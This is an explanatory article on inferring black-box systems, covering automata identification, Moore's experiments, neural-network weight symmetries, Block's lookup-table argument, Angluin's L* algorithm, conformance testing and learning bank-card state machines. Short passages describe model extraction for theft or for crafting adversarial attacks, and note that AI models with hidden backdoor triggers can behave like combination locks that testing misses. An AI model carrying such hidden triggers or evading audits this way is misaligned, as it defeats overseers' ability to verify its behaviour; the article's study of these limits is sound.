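# Reverse engineering black-box algorithms: results from security, adversarial examples and computability

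## What a black box is and what there is to infer about it

A black box is a system that an investigator can study only through its inputs and outputs. Reverse engineering one means working out, without opening it, the rule it follows, the numbers it stores, or just what it will do next. The box may be a cipher machine, a microwave oven, a program on someone else's server or a machine-learning model. The problem arose in electrical engineering. W. Ross Ashby, the British psychiatrist who gave it a chapter of *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), describes an engineer who can study a sealed box only through its input and output terminals. He adds that this sometimes happened literally, as when a secret bomb-sight went wrong and someone had to decide, without opening it, whether to return it for repair or scrap it.

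A query is one input the investigator chooses, together with the output the box returns. Ashby called the running record of inputs and outputs a protocol, and concluded that once the inputs and outputs are settled, everything anyone can learn about the box is a rearrangement of that record. With white-box access, by contrast, the investigator can read the code, the weights or the internal states.

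A record of past queries does not by itself determine the box's next answer. The investigator also has to assume something about what kind of thing the box is, and the hypothesis class is the set of candidate machines or models that this assumption allows. The engineer Lotfi Zadeh included such a class in his 1956 definition of the identification problem, which Gaines takes as his starting point in *General System Identification*. In Zadeh's definition, the investigator has a box, a space of inputs, and a class of models that, according to prior information, contains a model of the box. The investigator must find a member of the class that responds to every input as the box does.

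If the class of candidate models is too large, a model can fit every observation and still predict badly. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014), in *Understanding Machine Learning*, imagine a newcomer to an island who wants to predict from colour and softness whether a papaya will taste good. Suppose half of them do. The rule "repeat the verdict on any papaya already tasted, and call all others bad" makes no mistakes on the sample but is wrong about half of the papayas still to come. If the newcomer decides beforehand to consider only rules defined by a rectangle on a chart of colour against softness, a large enough sample protects against this. Gaines reports the same problem with automata. For any finite record, there is a finite automaton that reproduces it, but for sequences of independent random events the number of states it needs grows with the length of the record, so the automaton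 is little more than a copy of the record.

### What "the internals" can mean

Two programs that sort lists of numbers can return the same output for every input yet use different algorithms. One might use insertion sort, which takes the items one at a time and slides each back to its place among those already sorted. The other might use merge sort, which halves the list, sorts each half in the same way and then merges the halves.

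So they compute the same function, where "function" means only which output goes with which input. They differ in their algorithm, the sequence of steps that produces the output. The same algorithm can also have different implementations. A programmer can write merge sort in Python or C, with recursion or loops, and run it on a phone or a server. Parameters are the numbers that fill in a fixed design. For example, a merge sort may use insertion sort for short stretches of the list, and the length at which it does so is a parameter. Sorting programs have few parameters, while a neural network may have billions, which contain nearly everything specific to that network.

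Insertion sort and merge sort are functionally equivalent, meaning they give the same output on every input, so an investigator who sees only the sorted lists can never tell them apart. Their running times can distinguish them. On 1,000 numbers in reverse order, insertion sort makes 499,500 comparisons, and on 1,000 numbers already in order it makes 999. Merge sort makes about 5,000 either way. Absolute times depend on the computer, so the investigator uses the ratio between the two runs. Running time is here a side channel, an unintended output that depends on the internals. The inference assumes a hypothesis class containing only these two programs, since a merge sort with deliberate delays could show the same pattern of times as insertion sort.

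Which internals an investigator can infer therefore depends on what they count as an output. Ashby gives the example of a radio set, which has one diagram of connections when tested electrically and another when tested mechanically. Two parts joined by an insulator are connected in the mechanical diagram but not in the electrical one.

### State machines, classifiers and networks

A finite-state machine has a finite number of states, and its only memory is which state it is in. Its transition function gives the next state from the current state and the input, and its output function gives the output. Vaandrager (2017) observes in *Model Learning* that people learn such machines all the time, for example by pressing the buttons of a microwave, watching what happens and forming a mental diagram of its states.

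Ashby works through a small case. His box accepts two inputs, α and β, and shows one of four outputs, f, g, h or j. The record has seventeen entries and so sixteen transitions. Sorting them by input and by current output gives this table of what came next:

| Input | from f | from g | from h | from j |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | f | j | j | f |
| β | h | not observed | h | f |

Every transition that recurred in the record had the same outcome, so the record is consistent with a deterministic machine. This machine is easy to infer because its output shows its state. In many devices, two different states produce the same output, and the investigator can tell them apart only by what happens later.

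A classifier is a rule that assigns each input one label from a fixed list, as the papaya rule does with "tasty" and "not tasty". Many modern classifiers are neural networks, which compute in layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its incoming numbers by weights, adds up the products, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed non-linear function to the total. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. For example, if a unit has weights 2 and −1 and bias −1, inputs 3 and 1 give a total of 4, so the unit outputs 4. Inputs 1 and 3 give a total of −2, so it outputs 0. Training sets the weights and biases, which are the network's parameters. The number of layers, the number of units in each, and the choice of ReLU are part of its architecture.

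The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, the logit. A function called softmax turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the label is the first class. Logits of 7, 6 and 5 give exactly the same probabilities, so converting logits to probabilities loses some information. Reducing the probabilities to a label loses much more.

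A gradient is the list of rates at which an output changes as each input changes slightly. For the unit above, at inputs 3 and 1, it is (2, −1), so raising the first input by 0.1 raises the output by 0.2. At inputs 1 and 3 it is (0, 0), because the unit is off and small changes leave it off. Anyone who has the weights can calculate gradients directly. Without them, an investigator can estimate each rate by sending two neighbouring inputs and comparing the outputs, if the box returns numbers. If it returns only labels, two neighbouring inputs will usually get the same label, and comparing them won't reveal the rate.

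### What an investigator may be after

The possible targets differ a good deal in ambition:

- Predictions of the box's outputs, on the inputs that matter to the investigator.
- An equivalent function, which matches the box on every input, including inputs that nobody would ordinarily send.
- A readable description, such as a state diagram or a short set of rules, which a person can follow even if it is only approximate.
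- The parameters: the key of a cipher, or the weights of a network.
- One fact about the system. *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (2017), for example, goes after single attributes of a network, such as its architecture family or the optimisation algorithm that its developers used in training.

A copy that predicts well can do so in two senses, which Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, keep apart. Accuracy is the share of inputs on which the copy gives the right answer. Fidelity is the share on which it agrees with the original, right or wrong. If the original is right 90% of the time, a perfect copy has a fidelity of 100% and an accuracy of 90%, while a classifier that never errs has an accuracy of 100% and a fidelity of 90%. Formally, for a box $O$, a copy $\hat{O}$ and inputs $x$ drawn from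 a distribution $D$, fidelity is the probability that the two choose the same label:

$$\Pr_{x \sim D}\left[\arg\max \hat{O}(x) = \arg\max O(x)\right]$$

The distribution of inputs matters as much as the fidelity percentage. Two image classifiers may agree on nearly all ordinary photographs but disagree on altered ones. Functional equivalence means 100% fidelity on every distribution.

Recovering one target does not necessarily recover the others. The weights and architecture determine the function, but quite different weights can produce an equivalent function, and an investigator can sometimes establish a single fact about a system without recovering its weights, architecture or function. Gaines would add that the investigator's purpose is part of the problem from the start. People control complex systems with only crude knowledge of them, and someone who only wants to steer a system can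 ignore most of what it does.

### What varies in access

The newcomer with the papayas can learn only from a random sample, whereas Zadeh's investigator chooses the inputs. This helps when several models fit the record equally well, because he can look for an input for which their predictions differ and try it. An observer would have to wait for that input to turn up. Choosing well takes prior knowledge, though. Ashby remarks that an experimenter who knows nothing about a box may as well throw dice to decide what to try next.

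It also matters whether the box can be reset. *Model Learning* describes the standard way to query a state machine, which is to return it to its initial state, feed it a sequence of inputs and record the outputs. Some boxes can't be reset. In Ashby's table no entry leads back to g, so once the box has left that state, the missing cell can't be filled in. Ashby also gives the examples of an enemy mine that explodes under investigation and an animal that learns. A psychologist can get around the problem with the animal by using a fresh one of the same species.

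Black boxes also differ in how much they return. Jagielski and colleagues list five levels of output for classifiers, from least to most: the label alone (hard-label access), the label with its confidence score, the scores of the few most likely classes, the scores of all classes, and the logits.

Queries cost money and take time, so most investigators can make only a limited number of them. *Extracting Cloud-based Model with Prior Knowledge* (2023) defines the goal as building a copy, with at most *q* queries to the original, that reaches a fidelity of at least *t* on a validation set. Ashby's table has eight cells, so filling it would take at least eight steps even if the box had no inaccessible state. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, each commonly with 256 possible values, so no investigator could query more than a tiny fraction of the possible images.

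Finally, the box may be fixed, random or changing, and it can be hard to tell which from outside. Ashby shows this with a pendulum 40 cm long. Someone releases it at 30° and reads its position every quarter of a second. The next two readings are 10° and −24°. To check the last step, they release it at 10°, and a quarter of a second later it is at +3°. The pendulum looks erratic only because the record leaves out its velocity. If both angle and velocity are recorded, each state has one successor. If no such missing variable turns up, the investigator can use averages instead. Gaines points out that a perfect match is then no longer a meaningful goal, and the investigator has to trade simplicity against closeness of fit. A changing box is harder to study, because earlier answers may no longer hold. For example, the operator of an online service can replace the model between two queries.

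Researchers do not agree on what to call access that falls between black-box and white-box. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) use "grey-box" for limited access to the inner workings, such as the activations of some units or the probabilities from which a model samples its output. They call access to training data, source code and documentation "outside-the-box". In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), white-box access includes the training data, and the typical grey-box investigator is a company that runs another firm's model and has its logs and prompts but not its weights. By the definitions of Casper and colleagues, that company has only black-box access to the model, plus some outside-the-box information. Unlike Casper and colleagues, researchers who copy models usually count any score that a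 service returns as part of its output, so they still call a model black-box if it returns probabilities. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) proposes a rough ranking of access, independent of these labels, by how close it brings an auditor to being able to rebuild the system from scratch.

### Who pursues which target

Automata theorists usually want a finite-state machine exactly equivalent to the box, and they tend to assume they can reset the box. Control engineers settle for a model that predicts a plant or an aircraft well enough to control it. Code-breakers, and security researchers who attack commercial ciphers and devices, want the algorithm and the secret key, and will measure running time or power use if the ordinary outputs are not enough.

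Model extraction uses queries to copy a model's behaviour or parameters, and the target depends on the attacker's motive. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish theft from reconnaissance. A thief wants a model that does the job accurately and doesn't need to reproduce the original's mistakes. Someone planning a further attack wants fidelity, mistakes included, because they can use white-box methods on the copy and hope that the resulting attacks also work on the original. Finding adversarial examples, which are inputs with slight changes that alter a model's answer when they should not, often doesn't require a copy. Researchers look instead for the nearby part of the decision boundary, the set of inputs at which a classifier switches from one answer to another.

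Auditors mostly want particular facts, such as whether a hiring tool discriminates or whether some input makes a chatbot produce dangerous instructions. Computability theorists ask whether any procedure, even one that can read the code, could answer a given question correctly for every program.

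## Machines that no experiment can tell apart

State machines can be functionally equivalent, just as insertion sort and merge sort are. Because state machines have memory, two of them are equivalent only if, from their starting states, they give the same sequence of outputs for every sequence of inputs.

Functional equivalence divides machines into classes, one for each possible behaviour. Machines in the same class produce the same outputs for any inputs the investigator sends, so outputs can at best identify the class. To determine which machine is in the box, the investigator needs other evidence, such as a side channel or knowledge of who built it.

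### Experiments on a completely unknown machine

An investigator may be unable to identify even the class, because they can send only finitely many inputs. In his 1956 paper "Gedanken-experiments on sequential machines", the American mathematician Edward Moore considered finite-state machines in which each state shows a fixed output, as in Ashby's box. He proved that for any such machine and any finite experiment on it, some non-equivalent machine would have given the same results.

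Suppose a box has one button and one light. Someone presses the button 1,000 times and the light stays off. A machine with only one state, in which the light is off, fits this record. So does a machine with 1,002 states that counts the presses and turns the light on at the 1,001st. Resetting the box and running more trials doesn't help, because a counter could always turn the light on after more presses than the longest trial included. Most people would find the counter far-fetched, and they would usually be right, but only because of what they know about how people build boxes.

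If the investigator knows that the box has at most 1,000 states, the same record is enough to show that it will stay dark forever. Counting the start, the box has passed through 1,001 states, so at least one occurred twice. With only one button, the box must repeat the same cycle from then on, and every state in the cycle is dark. A bound on the number of states also makes identification possible for resettable machines with several inputs, though it may take many queries. Without a bound, according to the entry *Automata, experiments with* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, no algorithm can identify every automaton, although a large part of them can be identified. By Moore's result, an investigator who has the right description of the machine still can't confirm it by experiment alone.

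### Moore's four-state machine

Even someone who has the complete diagram of a machine may be unable to find out which state it was in when the experiment began. Moore's example has two inputs, 0 and 1, and four states:

| State | Output | Next state on input 0 | Next state on input 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The investigator has this table and one copy of the machine. If the output at the start is 1, the machine is in state 4. If it is 0, the machine is in state 1, 2 or 3, and for any two of these there is an input that separates them:

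- For 1 and 2, send 0. State 1 leads to state 4 and an output of 1, while state 2 leads to state 1 and an output of 0.
- For 1 and 3, send 1. State 1 leads to state 3 and an output of 0, while state 3 leads to state 4 and an output of 1.
- For 2 and 3, either input works, since state 3 always leads to an output of 1 and state 2 to an output of 0.

But the investigator has to choose which input to send first. If they send 0, states 1 and 3 both lead to state 4, and the outputs are the same from then on. If they send 1, states 1 and 2 both lead to state 3. So no single experiment can establish that the machine started in state 1. Choosing later inputs based on earlier outputs doesn't help, because two of the possible starting states have already led to the same state after the first input.

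An investigator can identify the starting state if they have two copies of the machine in that state, or one copy that they can return to it. They try inputs 0 and 1, each from the starting state. The outputs are 1 and 0 respectively if the machine started in state 1, 0 and 0 if it started in state 2, and 1 and 1 if it started in state 3. Even with one copy that cannot be reset, the investigator knows the machine's present state after a single input and can predict everything it will do from then on, though its starting state can remain unknown.

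Calude and Calude (2002), in *Automata*, produce a different kind of uncertainty by keeping Moore's transitions and changing the outputs, so that state 3 shows 1 and the others show 0. Each starting state now has an experiment that distinguishes it from the other three. For state 1, the experiment is to send 0 and then 1. The output stays at 0 throughout if the machine started in state 1, but ends in 1 if it started in state 2 or 4. Still, no single experiment distinguishes all four states. An investigator can test a guess about the starting state, but if the guess is wrong, the test may have made it impossible to find the right one.

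Calude and Calude compare Moore's result to Heisenberg's uncertainty principle in quantum mechanics, since an experiment that answers one question about the initial state changes the system and prevents an answer to another. They say the comparison is limited because someone could open the automaton and see which state it is in, whereas assuming that a quantum system has such a definite hidden state leads to a contradiction.

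### The minimal machine

Moore's machine has no superfluous states, since for each pair of states there is an experiment that tells them apart. Many other machines do have superfluous states. For example, suppose a box has a light that is on after an odd number of button presses and off after an even number. Its builder may have used four states, numbered 0 to 3, that the machine cycles through, with the light on in states 1 and 3. States 0 and 2 give the same outputs for any number of further presses, and so do states 1 and 3. Merging each pair leaves a machine with two states, on and off.

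Calude, Calude and Khoussainov (1996) show in *Deterministic Automata* that this works for every finite machine. They group the states that respond identically to every sequence of inputs and treat each group as one state of a new machine. The states in a group share an output, which becomes the output of the new state. Any given input also takes them all to states in a single group, because if it took two of them to states that some sequence could separate, that input followed by that sequence would separate the original two.

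The new machine has the fewest states of any machine with the same behaviour, and it is unique apart from the names of the states. If two minimal machines behave the same way, each state of one can be matched with the state of the other that responds in the same way. The matching is one to one because no two states of a minimal machine respond alike. On any input, matched states must also lead to matched states, or further inputs would reveal a difference between them. The two machines therefore differ only in the names of their states.

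Someone with the diagram can find the groups without trying infinitely many sequences. They group the states by output, then split any group whose members lead to different groups on the same input, and repeat until nothing splits. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, if a machine has $r$ states, all distinguishable, an experiment of length $r-1$ is enough to separate any two, and this bound can't be lowered. A countdown timer shows why, if reading the starting output counts as the first step. If the timer has five states in a row and a light that is on only in the last, starting in state 1 gives the same first three readings as starting in state 2, and the fourth differs.

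For finite automata, the question "which machine is in the box?" has a definite answer, as far as outputs can settle it. Two investigators who both succeed will draw the same minimal diagram, but they won't necessarily have found out how the box works inside. The box with the light may count to 4 or to 4,000,000 before starting again, and the two-state diagram is correct either way. Calude and colleagues give a pair of ten-state machines that behave identically, although no mapping of the states of one to those of the other preserves both the outputs and the transitions. These also have the same minimal machine.

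Whether two machines have "the same behaviour" depends on which starting states are compared. Calude and colleagues compare machines from every state, so each state of one must have a counterpart in the other. If the box always starts in the same state, the investigator should first drop any states it can't reach from there, since they never affect the output. A single long experiment may miss still more, because the box can leave a state and never return, as Ashby's box did with state g. Calude and Calude note that Moore's procedure fails to construct the minimal machine unless inputs can take the machine from each state to every other.

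### Different weights, same function

Neural networks raise the same issue with weights instead of states. Here are two networks with one input and one hidden unit, meaning a unit between the input and the output:

$$3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(6x-3)$$

At $x = 1$ both return 3, and at $x = 0$ both return 0. They agree everywhere, because multiplying the total inside a ReLU by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. In general, if a unit has incoming weights $w$, bias $b$ and outgoing weight $a$, then for any positive $c$

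$$a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w \cdot x + b) = \frac{a}{c}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(c\,w \cdot x + c\,b).$$

This is the scaling symmetry. Each hidden unit has its own $c$, so even a network with one hidden unit belongs to an infinite family of equivalent networks.

The order of the hidden units makes no difference either, a property called permutation symmetry. If two units in the same layer swap places, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, the next layer adds up the same terms in a different order. A layer of 10 units has 3,628,800 possible orders, and the network computes the same function with each of them.

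Researchers who extract weights from a black box therefore say that they have recovered them "up to symmetry", meaning that reordering the hidden units and rescaling them by positive factors would turn the recovered weights into the original ones. One can choose a standard member of each family of equivalent networks, much as the minimal machine is the standard member of its class. For example, one can scale each unit until its vector of incoming weights has length 1, and then sort the units by a fixed rule. Both networks above then become $6\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.5)$.

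Unlike the minimal machine, though, this standard form doesn't always settle whether two networks are equivalent. The networks

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathrm{ReLU}(x+1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x-1) - 1$$

both return $x$ for every $x$, but no reordering or rescaling turns one into the other, since their units switch on at different points. Other weights may leave no trace in the outputs at all. If every input lies between 0 and 1, a unit that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x-5)$ is always off, and nobody can find its weights by querying the network. A claim to have recovered weights up to symmetry thus depends on assumptions that rule out such cases.

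Equivalent networks can also start to give different outputs if someone trains them further. At $x = 1$, a small step of ordinary gradient descent with the same settings changes the output of $3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(2x-1)$ by about 1.7 times as much as that of $\mathrm{ReLU}(6x-3)$, because the first network's output is more sensitive to some of its weights. An investigator who could train the box further and then query it could tell the two apart.

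### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block considers an extreme case of how much two systems with the same behaviour can differ. He argues against a definition of intelligence derived from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Under this definition, intelligence is the capacity to produce sensible replies to any sequence of remarks.

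Block imagines a test that lasts an hour. Only finitely many conversations can be typed in an hour, so a large team of programmers could in principle write a tree of conversations, with a sensible reply to every opening remark, another to everything the judge might type next, and so on. The machine finds the judge's latest remark on the current branch and types the stored reply. The programmers might choose the replies that a particular person, whom Block calls Aunt Bertha, would give. If they predict her perfectly, the machine and Aunt Bertha are functionally equivalent for an hour of typing.

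According to Block, the table nevertheless "has the intelligence of a toaster", since any cleverness in the replies is the programmers'. He concludes that no capacity for sensible behaviour is enough for intelligence, and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. He answers the objection that he is merely changing the meaning of the word with the story of a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by relaying each one's moves to the other. People stop calling the man a genius once they learn his method. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, rejects the argument because it holds that the machine's lack of intelligence lies in its linguistic behaviour and not in the nature of its processes.

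A common response is that no such table could exist. Block considers an estimate that there are $10^{15}$ meaningful 20-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, which gives $10^{1500}$ possible conversations. The tree is smaller, because it needs only one reply to each remark, but with 50 remarks from the judge it still has about $10^{750}$ branches. The observable universe contains roughly $10^{80}$ particles, which is fewer than the number of branches by the judge's sixth remark.

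Block replies that his argument requires only that the table be logically possible, because the definition is a claim about what intelligence is. This seems right about the definition. But someone examining an actual box can assume that it is smaller than the universe, which excludes the complete table just as a limit of 1,000 states excludes the counter with the light. Block suggests that a smaller vocabulary, an imperfect human standard and various programming tricks might make some variant physically possible, but he admits that such tricks only postpone the explosion in size.

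Any fixed table also runs out if the judge may continue indefinitely. Block points out that people run out too, as nobody could pass a 500-year test. He grants that people would probably go on indefinitely if they had unlimited memory and never tired or died, but this is a claim about the mechanisms inside them, which a behavioural definition was supposed to avoid. He makes a similar reply to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who wanted the definition to also require that the system avoid an exponential explosion of search. That condition concerns how the system produces its replies, so in Block's view adding it concedes his main point.

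A system could stay within a limit on size and still not reason as Aunt Bertha does. Block describes a computer that calculates the movements of every particle in a person's body to work out what the person would type. It needs no table and could continue for a decade with the same equipment. Block thinks it would not be intelligent either, though he says he has only sketched the argument.

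## Learning a finite-state machine exactly from queries

Moore showed that no finite experiment can identify a machine of unknown size. In 1987 the American computer scientist Dana Angluin showed that a learner can still identify any finite-state machine with a manageable number of queries if a teacher who knows the machine checks the learner's guesses. Her algorithm is called L* (read "L star"). Thirty years later, Vaandrager wrote that the most efficient learning algorithms in use all followed her approach.

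The learner, a person or a program, can ask two kinds of question. A membership query is an ordinary query, a sequence of inputs sent after a reset. The name comes from formal language theory, where the question is whether a string belongs to a set. In an equivalence query, the learner submits a complete state diagram. The teacher either confirms that the diagram is equivalent to the box or gives a counterexample, a sequence for which the diagram and the box produce different outputs.

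### The observation table

Suppose a box has two buttons, a and b, and a light that is on whenever a and b have each been pressed an even number of times. The light is on at the start, since zero is even. The learner knows about the buttons and the light but not the rule.

The learner can't see the states, but it can name a state by a sequence of presses that leads to it, and can distinguish it from other states by what the light does after further presses. L* records this in an observation table. Each row stands for a sequence of presses, and each column for a possible continuation. Each entry records whether the light is on after the row's sequence followed by the column's continuation. If two rows differ anywhere, their sequences lead to different states. If they are the same, the learner assumes for now that the sequences lead to the same state.

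The upper part of the table contains the sequences that the learner uses to name states. The lower part contains those sequences with one more press, unless they are already in the upper part, and shows where the transitions lead. Before drawing a diagram, the learner makes sure that the table meets two conditions:

- It is closed if every row in the lower part matches some row in the upper part. If one doesn't, the box has reached a state that the upper part lacks, and the learner moves that row up.
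- It is consistent if any two matching rows in the upper part still match after the same extra press. If they don't, the two sequences lead to different states after all, and the learner adds a column that shows the difference.

The learner begins with only the start in the upper part and one column, for the light as it is now. The light is on at the start and off after a or b. No row in the upper part has the light off, so the table isn't closed. The learner moves a up and queries aa and ab:

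| Part | Sequence | Light now |
|---|---|---|
| upper | start | on |
| upper | a | off |
| lower | b | off |
| lower | aa | on |
| lower | ab | off |

This table is closed and consistent, and it gives a diagram with two states, "on" and "off". From "on", either button leads to "off". From "off", a leads back to "on" and b changes nothing. The learner submits the diagram and the teacher answers with the counterexample bb. After two presses of b the light is on, but in the diagram it is off.

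The learner adds bb and its beginning, b, to the upper part and fills in the missing entries. The rows for a and b now match, since the light is off after each. But one more press of a turns the light on in the first case (aa) and leaves it off in the second (ba). The table is therefore inconsistent, and the learner adds a column for the light after a further press of a:

| Part | Sequence | Light now | After a |
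|---|---|---|---|
| upper | start | on | off |
| upper | a | off | on |
| upper | b | off | off |
| upper | bb | on | off |
| lower | aa | on | off |
| lower | ab | off | off |
| lower | ba | off | off |
| lower | bba | off | on |
| lower | bbb | off | off |

The upper part now has three different rows, so the next diagram has three states. This diagram is still wrong because it treats b and ab, which have the same row, as one state. The teacher's counterexample is abb. In the diagram, the final b leads from that state back to the start, where the light is on. In the box, the light is off because a has been pressed once.

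The learner adds ab and abb to the upper part. The rows for b and ab match, but after another b the light is on in one case and off in the other, so the learner adds a column for the light after a further press of b. The table then has four different rows, and the rows with one more press give the transitions:

| State | Light now | After a | After b | Next state on a | Next state on b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
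| start | on | off | off | a | b |
| a | off | on | off | start | ab |
| b | off | off | on | ab | start |
| ab | off | off | off | b | a |

The teacher confirms this diagram. Its four states correspond to both counts being even, only the count of a being odd, only the count of b being odd, and both counts being odd. The learner needed three equivalence queries and the box's responses to 27 different sequences.

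### Why it stops, and what it costs

Two sequences that lead to the same state of the box always have the same row, whatever columns the learner adds. So if the minimal machine has $n$ states, the table has at most $n$ different rows. Each counterexample adds at least one different row. Otherwise the learner would draw the same diagram again, which is impossible because the new diagram must agree with the table, and the table now includes the counterexample. The learner therefore submits at most $n$ diagrams. Once there are $n$ different rows, every state has its own row and every transition in the diagram is correct.

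The original algorithm adds every beginning of a counterexample to the table, which is wasteful if the counterexample is long. Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire found that one well-chosen column is enough. To find it, the learner replaces longer and longer beginnings of the counterexample with the sequence that names the corresponding state in the diagram, until the box's response changes. With the counterexample abb and the three-state diagram, replacing a changes nothing, since a names its own state, and the light is off after abb. But in the diagram ab leads to the state named b, and replacing ab with b gives bb, after which the light is on. So ab and b can't lead to the same state, and the learner adds the remaining press, b, as a column because it tells them apart.

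The change can be found by repeatedly halving the range in which it must lie, so a counterexample of length $m$ takes about $\log_2 m$ membership queries. University of Oxford's *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries*, a set of lecture notes, gives the total for a box with $d$ inputs as at most

$$n^2(1+d) + n\log_2 m.$$

The first term counts the entries in the table, which has up to $n$ rows for states, $nd$ rows for transitions, and $n$ columns. With 100 states, 10 inputs and counterexamples of up to 1,000 presses, the total is about 111,000 membership queries, along with at most 100 equivalence queries. Testing every sequence of 99 presses would take $10^{99}$ membership queries.

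L* needs both kinds of query to be this efficient. Angluin (1990) proves in *Negative Results for Equivalence Queries* that no algorithm using equivalence queries alone can identify every finite-state machine in time polynomial in the machine's size and the length of the counterexamples. She notes that membership queries alone aren't enough for this either, even if the learner knows a limit on the number of states. L* also assumes a reset, but Rivest and Schapire later found a randomised algorithm that works without one.

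### When there is no teacher

A real box answers only membership queries. Answering equivalence queries about a bank's card reader would require already knowing its state diagram, which would leave little reason to learn it. In practice, researchers replace the teacher with conformance testing. They send the box a set of test sequences and compare its outputs with those of the learner's proposed diagram. Any test on which the outputs differ is a counterexample, and the learner stops when the outputs agree on every test.

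Lee and Yannakakis, in *Conformance Testing*, describe how to choose tests for a box with a reliable reset. For each state in the diagram, the tester resets the box, sends inputs that should lead to that state, and then sends inputs that distinguish it from other states, repeating this until every other state is ruled out. For each transition, the tester resets the box, goes to the transition's starting state, sends the transition's input, and checks the resulting state in the same way. This takes at most on the order of $dn^3$ inputs, and some machines require that many.

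If the box passes, it is equivalent to the diagram, provided that it doesn't change during the test and has no more states than the diagram. The box with two buttons doesn't meet the second condition, because it has four states and the learner's incorrect diagram has three. For that diagram, this procedure produces sequences such as aba and bba, all of which are already in the learner's table. The learner drew the diagram from those responses, so the box passes every test even though the diagram is wrong. To allow for one extra state, the tester also has to try every possible input between reaching a state and checking it. The tests then include abb, which reveals the error.

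Allowing for $k$ extra states multiplies the number of tests by about $d^k$, because the tester has to try every sequence of $k$ inputs. With ten inputs and three extra states, that is a factor of 1,000. Moore showed that without any limit on the number of states, no finite set of tests can identify the machine.

Random testing is an alternative that doesn't require a limit. In *Queries and Concept Learning*, Angluin (1988) replaces each equivalence query with tests on sequences drawn at random from some distribution. A diagram that is wrong on at least 1% of sequences drawn from that distribution has less than a 1% chance of passing 459 tests, since $0.99^{459} \approx 0.0099$. Because the learner may test several diagrams, Angluin increases the number of tests each time to keep the overall risk of accepting such a diagram below a chosen level. The final diagram is then probably right on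 most sequences drawn from the distribution, but it may still be wrong on sequences that the distribution rarely produces.

### The combination lock

Even with a limit on the number of states, exact identification may be unaffordable. Consider a lock with $n$ states in a row and $d$ buttons. In each state except the last, one button moves the lock forward and every other button sends it back to the start. A light comes on in the last state. To reach it, someone has to press the right $n-1$ buttons in succession, and there are

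$$d^{\,n-1}$$

possible combinations. With ten buttons and seven states, that is a million.

Suppose the investigator knows all of this except which buttons are right. The light can come on only if the last six presses were the combination, so each press tests at most one combination. If the light stays off, the investigator has ruled out only that combination. In the worst case, they have to try all the combinations but one. Yannakakis, in *Testing, Optimization, and Games*, credits this argument to Moore. At one combination per second, a lock with seven states takes up to eleven and a half days, and one with twelve states can take over 3,000 years. Random testing does no better. A diagram in which the light never comes on is wrong about only one in a million sequences of six presses, so 459 random tests would almost certainly miss the error.

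L* doesn't get around this, because it relies on the teacher to find the combination. The learner can submit the diagram in which the light never comes on, and any counterexample must contain the combination. Angluin's 1988 paper shows that if the secret is a string of $n$ bits and the teacher answers only yes or no, without counterexamples, the learner may need $2^n - 1$ queries, even with both kinds of query available. In her proof, an opponent who hasn't settled on a secret keeps answering no for as long as any candidate remains, and each answer eliminates at most one candidate.

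Programs with hidden triggers, including AI models, can behave like combination locks. *The Closer You Look, The More You Learn* (McMahon Stone, Thomas and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a small protocol with a backdoor that lets in anyone who repeats the opening message about a dozen times. A standard combination of learning and conformance testing needs about 360,000 queries to discover the backdoor and hasn't finished after a million. The example resembles a real flaw in a Wi-Fi implementation that let an attacker force weaker encryption after three failed steps of the connection procedure. According to McMahon Stone and colleagues, most studies test for only a few extra steps, often two. Their tool recognises states by reading the running program's memory, which makes deep states easier to find but requires more than black-box access.

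### Card readers, bank cards and web encryption

To apply L* to a real device, researchers need a way to reset the device and a translator between the symbols in the diagram and the bytes or button presses it accepts. SIDN Labs' *Black box security analysis* (2019) lists bank cards, Wi-Fi and several encrypted internet protocols among the systems analysed with the method.

One target of automatic learning was the e.dentifier2, a handheld reader for online banking at the Dutch bank ABN-AMRO. Customers could connect it to a computer by USB and approved transactions by pressing its OK button. Radboud University's lecture slides *Stateful Fuzzing* describe a flaw in which a strange sequence of USB commands bypassed that button, and cite a 2012 paper for it. Chalupar, Peherstorfer and colleagues (2014) later tested whether automatic learning could reveal the flaw, in *Automated Reverse Engineering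 using Lego®*. They built a Lego robot to press the reader's buttons and controlled it from a laptop through a Raspberry Pi. They merged actions that usually occur together to reduce the number of inputs. The diagram they learned for one version of the reader had four states and showed the flaw, while the diagram for a newer version had three states and did not show it.

Fides Aarts and colleagues learned state diagrams for bank cards from several Dutch and German banks, MasterCard credit cards from Dutch and Swedish banks, and a British Visa debit card. Vaandrager reports that each card took 855 to 1,696 queries, including conformance tests, and that the diagrams had four to eight states. The applications on the Dutch cards were identical, but all the other cards differed from one another. The researchers noticed some peculiarities but no security problems. This is reassuring about short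 sequences of commands, but so few tests couldn't have ruled out a flaw that appears only after a long, specific sequence.

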